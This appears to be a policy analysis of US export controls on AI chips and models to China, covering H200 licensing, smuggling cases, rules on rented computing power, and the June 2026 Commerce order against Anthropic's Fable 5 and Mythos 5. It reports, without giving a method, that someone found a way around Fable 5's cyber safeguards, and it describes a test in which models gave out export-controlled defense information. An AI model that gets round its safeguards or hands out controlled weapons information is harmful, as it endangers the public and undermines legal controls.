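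The rule makes measurement a direct part of export licensing but defines it loosely. It requires the laboratory to have "expertise" but not accreditation under a standard such as ISO/IEC 17025, and it doesn't name a test procedure. TPP is a theoretical maximum that real programs seldom reach. A laboratory that only ran software would get a lower number than the one on the application, so it probably also has to examine the chip's design and clock speed. Testing can catch a mislabeled chip, but no comparable test exists for the buyer's promises, which matter more once the chips are in China.

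In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS said it made the change because controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued early on that a DRAM shortage would limit how many licenses BIS could grant under the supply condition, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). BIS nevertheless approved several hundred thousand chips by May.

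### Why the chips must pass through the United States

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, even for the same chips and the same buyer. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so in practice Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before shipping them to China.

BIS gives no separate reason for treating reexports differently. One explanation is that sending chips through the United States lets American officials inspect a shipment and an American laboratory test it before it leaves. Another is tariff revenue. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips with specifications close to those in the BIS rule. Covington concluded that the tariff would presumably apply to foreign-made chips when they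 arrived for testing. If Nvidia could ship directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, the U.S. government would not collect the tariff.

The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies operating outside China. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Beijing than in Singapore. This is hard to explain on security grounds, because American officials could more easily see what Alibaba did with the chips in Singapore.

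### The revenue share, the tariff and the Constitution

The tariff replaced an arrangement from August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, in connection with the licenses to sell them. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. In December the president raised the share to 25 percent for the H200. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

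Lawyers raised two objections to the charge of 15 percent of revenue. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The Constitution's Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and it makes no exception for national security. The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a charge on cargo at American ports as a user fee for harbor services. The Court unanimously held that it was an unconstitutional tax on exports, because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo rather than the services they used. The 15 percent charge has the same problem because it is based on revenue.

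The administration presented the 15 percent share as a deal the companies had accepted, and the White House said at the time that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. The companies' consent is a weak defense of the arrangement, because they can't make the sales without a license from the same government.

The 25 percent tariff is much easier to defend legally. It is an import duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and the Export Clause doesn't apply to imports. The importer owes the duty when the chips arrive, whether or not BIS later grants a license, so the duty is hard to describe as an application fee.

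Critics can still argue that the tariff is in substance an export tax. It exempts chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain, so chips for an American data center can enter duty-free while chips bound for China are taxed. The chips bound for China also enter the United States only because the BIS rule requires it. A court might look past the tariff's form, as the Supreme Court did with the harbor charge, but it would have to treat a tax on the import as a tax on the later export. The case may never reach a judge, because the company that pays the duty has the clearest right to sue but good reason not to antagonize the officials who license its products.

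### What BIS has licensed and what China has let in

Almost a year after the president's announcement, far fewer H200s had reached mainland China than BIS had approved. Washington had moved fairly quickly on the approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Under Secretary Kessler pressed his staff to speed them up.

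The best figures come from BIS records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made public on November 19, 2026, using a power that ECRA gives him. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked BIS for permission to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals run from December 2025 through May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that they include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

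BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, but it didn't necessarily reject the applications for the rest. Officials may still have been considering some applications or may have approved others for smaller quantities, and several applications may have sought the same chips. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated outlet's summary of the documents, mentions a single Nvidia application to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, nearly three times the total BIS approved for Tencent. The volume cap may explain part of the gap. To approve all 3.4 million chips, BIS would have needed evidence that Americans had bought nearly 7 million of the same models.

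All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Their listing doesn't by itself break the January rule, which uses the EAR's own definition of a military user, with different criteria from the Pentagon's. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on that definition. The Commerce Department responded that applicants have to meet significant security requirements before they qualify for case-by-case review.

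Few of the approved chips were exported at first. In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler called the exports so far "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In January it had reportedly told companies that it would not approve H200 imports except in special cases such as university research, and Covington warned that Chinese regulators might block many of the sales that American ones allowed. China later relaxed this a little, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American license was thought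 to allow it to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Many of the H200s seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says about 600,000 were waiting there in early November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already reached the country named on their licenses, but they still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The same report says Chinese officials planned to admit fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips. Beijing was trying to keep its AI companies competitive without letting them depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

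The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, put licensed sales of Hopper products to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. A year earlier, eight-chip H200 servers had been selling in China for about 2 million yuan, or more than $30,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales, some of the chips reached China by another route, or the two unnamed people behind the estimate were wrong.

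Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese demand had meanwhile moved to products that comply with the export rules. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined sticker price of over $35 billion. The orders may not all be filled, but their value is more than 14 times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. This suggests that where BIS sets the lower thresholds may now matter more to Chinese companies than how it treats the H200.

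BIS still reviews license applications for Nvidia's Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial, a policy it could change with another rule. Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill in January that would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The bill would also let Congress review other advanced chip exports, as it does major arms sales.

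## Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power

A Chinese company that can't get a license for Nvidia's best chips has had three other ways to use them. It could pay smugglers to bring the chips into China, buy them through a foreign subsidiary, or rent time on chips that someone else owned. Smuggling has always been illegal. BIS has required licenses for sales to foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, though for about a year it was unclear whether the requirement still applied. Renting was generally legal until November 2026.

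### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through companies that look like ordinary customers, then send them to China under false papers, often through a third country. On December 8, 2025, the day President Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in one such case. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Prosecutors said people working with the smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and declared the goods as generic computer parts.

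In a smaller case from November 2025, prosecutors in Florida accused four people of sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. The defendants allegedly bought them through a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never handled real estate. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege the group sent many of the servers on to China and set up nonworking copies for inspectors to find.

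Under ECRA, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving intent. For $160 million worth of chips, the civil penalty could reach $320 million. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting, which may be worse than the fine for a legitimate chip distributor but matters much less to a shell company that its owners can abandon.

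Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to support almost any view of how well the controls work. The median is about a sixth of the number of chips BIS approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months of 2025.

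Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged for the first time on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

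BIS has mostly relied on sellers to spot smugglers. In May 2025 it published a list of warning signs, such as a data center that can't show it has enough electricity for the chips it is ordering. This helps with the first sale, but chips often pass through server makers and resellers before anyone uses them, and Nvidia may never deal with the final buyer. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had come to recognize that no company could stop smuggling alone. That is probably true, but the conclusion also suits Nvidia, which is under investigation.

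### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to give the government a way to find out whether a chip has been diverted. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible at the time of enactment.

The bill allows several methods. Inspectors could visit the data center, or the company could attest to where its chips are. The most demanding option is for the chip to answer a signal, or "ping", from a server at a known location. The time the answer takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

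Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner of a smuggled chip can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it, or another computer in Singapore could answer in its place.

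Location checks accurate to a few hundred kilometers could distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not a chip in Hanoi from one just across the Chinese border. A slow answer might come from a smuggled chip or from a bad connection, and a disconnected chip won't answer at all, so officials would still need to investigate. The checks also wouldn't reveal who is renting a chip that hasn't been smuggled.

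In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But his account is easier to believe because Huang told senators that Nvidia had already deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

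The choice of method may matter more than whether pinging works. Commerce would decide which mechanism to require, and on-site audits alone could be enough. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. The New York case supports this objection. If prosecutors are right, people who knew inspectors were coming had time to build a fake data center.

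The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Its chances improved on December 3, when Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for stronger restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Foreign subsidiaries and shell companies

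The license requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China became uncertain in May 2025, when the administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. That rule had also rewritten parts of the older controls, so some sellers could argue that a sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Southeast Asia no longer needed a license.

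BIS rejected that reading on Sunday, May 31, 2026, in guidance stating that the requirement had been in place since 2023 and still applied. One unnamed source in the chip supply chain estimated to Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap in the meantime, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. If other sellers received no such letter, they could have thought they were free to make sales that Nvidia knew were restricted.

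The guidance stopped further sales but let data centers keep using and servicing the chips they had already installed, so Chinese subsidiaries kept the computing power they had acquired.

A larger gap is that a company's headquarters can be hard to establish. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a license because on paper it was Singaporean. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws on New York Times reporting to describe how the company got started:

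- In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese-headquartered companies, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singaporean company.
- Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and had never run a data center.
- It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but Alibaba had agreed to be its main customer, and it went on to raise billions of dollars in financing.

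McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks investigators need to establish whether Nvidia ignored these warning signs. Huang denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, so the size of the largest known case remains unclear. Some of Megaspeed's business may have been lawful. If it really was a Singaporean company, it could rent computing power to Alibaba, because BIS did not yet regulate such rentals.

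McGuire describes another gap, this one inside the United States. Megaspeed reportedly went on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list in June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of its main suppliers had been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. A company can sell chips to Aivres in California without a license because a domestic sale isn't an export. Aivres would need a license to send the chips to a restricted buyer abroad, but that leaves an affiliate of a listed company responsible for checking who the buyer is.

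### Why renting was legal

Someone who rents computing power sends data and instructions to a distant data center and gets results back, without receiving any controlled hardware or technology. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

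These opinions made sense when most people rented computers to run websites. Once computing power became the main constraint on training AI models, the opinions let a Chinese company get nearly everything the chip controls were supposed to deny it. The company mainly gave up control, since the data center's owner could cut off its access.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would add remote access to the activities that ECRA allows BIS to control. BIS could then require a license for renting out computing power. In November BIS instead used its existing powers under ECRA, so it had to apply the rule to the chips rather than the rental.

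### The end-use control on data centers

The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the sender has "knowledge" that the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. The rule also applies if the company is a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

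The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can therefore rent a Chinese company up to 757 H100s without reaching the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its leading model of late 2024, on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 H100s. Companies now train leading models with many times more computing power, so a Chinese company that stayed under the limit at one data center could develop a respectable model but probably not one that competes with the best.

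The rule adds together computing power from "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If Alibaba rents 600 H100s at one site and 200 at a linked site, the total is 800, and the operator needs a license. If the two sites have different owners and are not linked, each appears to stay below the threshold. A customer could in principle rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centers. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but the customer could easily use them to run a finished model or conduct separate experiments.

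A data center may also need a license for chips it already has. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent. The company needs a license first, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS uses this rule to regulate much of the rental market without calling rentals exports.

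The approach works less well for services that were already running. Data centers that were supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19, 2026, must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen that threat because these operators relied on BIS's opinions and have not changed what they do. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

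The deadline is short, given that license applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. An operator that applies in December could easily still be waiting for an answer in mid-February.

BIS reviews applications case by case. This has an odd result for the newest chips. Alibaba would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy B200s for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could get a case-by-case review to rent them to Alibaba. One defense of the difference is that the Malaysian company can cut off Alibaba's access if BIS objects. McGuire writes that the rule prohibits China from renting large quantities of restricted chips, but the amount Chinese companies can rent will depend on the licenses BIS grants.

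The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat as advanced AI models. Under the exemption, companies like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations, don't need a license to serve ordinary users abroad. But recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and a data center's operator may not be able to see what a customer is computing. Officials would have to rely on contracts, usage patterns or the customer's word.

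### Licenses for five more countries

BIS also began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This requirement targets smugglers and shell companies as much as it targets renters, because officials can now examine a buyer like Megaspeed before it receives any chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

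Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a license to rent a large number of the chips to Alibaba, because the end-use control applies to data centers wherever their owners are based.

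The exclusion makes some sense for enforcement, since American officials can more easily inspect and punish an American company. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones, which governments in the region may see as its real purpose. BIS gave them further reason for concern by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

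### A tighter presumption for chip foundries

A company barred from buying AI chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. Huawei got its TSMC-made parts this way, apparently through the Chinese designer Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS responded in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) by presuming that advanced chips from unapproved designers are restricted.

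One way a foundry could overcome the presumption was for it, or an approved company that packaged the chip, to confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a chip below the limit is unlikely to be a powerful AI processor. Packagers matter because a designer can order several small pieces of silicon that each look harmless and have another company join them into one large processor.

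The November rule removes some of these options for designers that are located in places where AI chips need a license, or whose ultimate parent is. A shell company that a Chinese designer sets up in such a place will find it harder to pass as an ordinary local customer. McGuire, who had complained in May that BIS was leaving this gap open, welcomed the change.

Legitimate designers in the same countries and the factories that serve them lose those options too. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports concern that the narrower "fast track" for approved packagers will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

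### Whether the rule can work

The government argues that the rule is needed because controls that apply only to ownership are easy to avoid. A Chinese company can train the same model on a rented chip in Malaysia as on one it owns in Beijing. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and warns that large amounts of computing power could help a rival develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been using such loopholes for years.

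The old position, under which Alibaba needed a license to buy a thousand chips in Kuala Lumpur but not to rent them there, is hard to defend. The stronger doubts about the new rule concern enforcement. Data centers must now find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, which sellers apparently failed to do with Megaspeed. A large public contract with Tencent will be easy to identify, but one with a new Singaporean company that resells computing power may not be. The rule will probably reduce the rentals that officials could already see more than those they could not.

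The new control also leaves out data centers in the United States, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia isn't causing an export. Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill in June 2026 to address this gap, but it would let cloud companies choose whether to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It is strange to require a license for a Malaysian company's rentals while asking American companies only for voluntary reports, although the government can investigate an American data center under US law.

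Some of the harm will fall on countries that Washington wants as customers. Data center operators in Southeast Asia may lose Chinese tenants that helped pay for their buildings, and local buyers must wait for licenses that American competitors don't need. Some may turn to Chinese chips, if Huawei can make enough to export. If BIS can't process the new applications promptly, a case-by-case policy will work like a ban for operators who follow the rules and do little to stop those who never apply.

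## Export controls on AI models

A Chinese company that can't get enough chips to train a leading AI model could try to use an American one instead. It might obtain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and run its own copy. It might use the model over the internet, or it might want only one answer, such as a method for making a controlled radar part. US export rules treat these three cases differently. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stretched the rules by barring foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models at all.

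### Weights, access and outputs

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for the government's export control powers. Weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer objects.

When a customer uses a model over the internet, the customer receives the model's answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS's advisory opinions treat this much like rented computing power. Using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on BIS's website.

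The answer itself is a third matter, because it may contain technical information that the EAR control.

| What a foreign user gets | What the developer hands over | Usual treatment under the EAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the weights | The whole model | An export, unless the weights are already public |
| Use of the model over the internet | Answers only | A service rather than an export, under BIS's opinions |
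| One particular answer | The information in it | An export if the information is controlled technology |

BIS has traditionally focused much more on what users receive than on what they can do with it. Someone who queries a model every day may get nearly as much from it as someone who owns a copy, but the developer can cut off the person who only queries it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border in such cases as "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

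### Controlled information in a model's answers

A model's answer can be an export even if access to the model isn't. The EAR define technology by what the information is for, so instructions for making a controlled part count as technology whether an engineer or a model wrote them. The State Department's arms export rules work similarly.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a Law Reform Institute test of whether AI models give out export-controlled information. The institute asked models from four leading American developers for technical information about several kinds of defense article, and a specialist in the arms export rules helped judge the answers. Every model answered in at least one category with information that those rules would probably control. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get around safeguards.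 They didn't build anything to check the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong.

The exporter in such a case is probably the company that runs the model, because it decides who may use the model and what the safeguards block. Since civil penalties don't require intent, the company could be liable even if a user got around the safeguards with a deceptive prompt.

Much of what a model writes is already public, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover published information. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Opening the model to the public doesn't make its answers "published" either, since the company sends each answer to only one person.

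To follow the rules exactly, a company would have to classify each answer and know the reader's location and nationality. In an example from Just Security, a company might be able to send a piece of information to a Canadian in Canada without a license, need a license to share it with a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to send it to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their location and nationality, and an expert may need hours to classify a single document. A company could refuse every question in a controlled field, but those fields include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, and Chinese competitors would still answer those questions.

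The problem is easier to manage inside a company, because an employer knows its employees' nationalities and can log what they ask the model, as universities and defense contractors already do with other controlled technology. Controls may also be more necessary there, because models in development can be more capable than the public versions and lack some of their safeguards.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

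BIS put weights on the Commerce Control List once, in January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was mainly about chips, and it eased its worldwide license requirement for some countries. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) describes three tiers:

- **Tier 1** consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could get advanced chips with few limits.
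- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India and Singapore. Each country had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips, although approved companies could get more.
- **Tier 3** was the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, along with Macau. They remained under the existing restrictions.

The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It covered models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives the minimum time needed to reach the threshold:

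10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 14 million chip-hours

That is 10,000 chips running at full speed for about two months. Real training takes longer because chips never run at full speed the whole time. DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, would have been well below the threshold.

BIS chose to measure models by training computation, which a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model. But training computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with less of it. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. As published models improved, the control would therefore have applied to fewer closed models.

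ECCN 4E091 also gave BIS a way to regulate rented computing power. If a Chinese company trained a model in an American cloud provider's data center and then took the weights to China, the provider might have helped to export them. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rule presumed that certain rentals would lead to an unauthorized export of this kind. BIS was trying to control rentals through the models trained in the data center, whereas in November 2026 it controlled them through the chips supplied to it.

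Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and allied governments.

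The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, and BIS took another 18 months to do so. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, in response to a request from Senator Warren, GAO decided that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA.

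BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented computing power. BIS stated that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept both a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

ECCN 4E091 is gone, and BIS has not replaced it. Unless another entry covers them, unpublished weights are presumably EAR99, so a developer would need a license to export them only for restricted buyers, uses and destinations. In practice, leading developers guard their closed weights for commercial reasons. Still, it is odd that BIS regulates the chips used to train a model in such detail but has no specific control on the trained model.

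### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. The model was a limited version of Mythos 5, whose hacking ability had led the company to offer it only to selected organizations. Officials then learned from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher disclosed the finding and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on.

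On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license to export or transfer either model, and Commerce counted any release to a foreign person as an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering all access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". US citizens and permanent residents kept the right to use the models, but a bank in Toronto lost it, as did a French engineer working on a visa in Anthropic's offices.

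The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities that quickly, so the company switched off both models that evening for everyone, including users the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

The order came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for officials to examine new models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued to overturn the order.

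Commerce partly eased the controls on June 26. In a second letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. The controls on Mythos 5 remained for everyone else, and those on Fable 5 didn't change. Foreign companies and governments that had been using Fable 5 still didn't know when they would get it back.

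On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company restored access on July 1, so the public was without Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

### Two accounts of the weakness

Rozenshtein relates the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which he said would allow the "operability of a cyber weapon." Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, Commerce turned to export controls as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness," according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

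Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the release, government agencies and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic conceded that narrower methods exist for every company's safeguards, but argued that if one of those were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

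The two sides agreed that someone had found a weakness but disagreed about how much it mattered. Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the demonstration, and the outcome of the dispute is consistent with either view. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and that some routine programming requests would temporarily go to an older model. The company also promised the government early access to future models for testing. Anthropic may have been fixing a serious problem, as officials had asked, or accepting a worse product to get its customers back.

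Some people suspected another motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI limited the release of its new model on June 26 at the government's request. Semafor reports that officials also worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, which is an ordinary concern for an export control agency.

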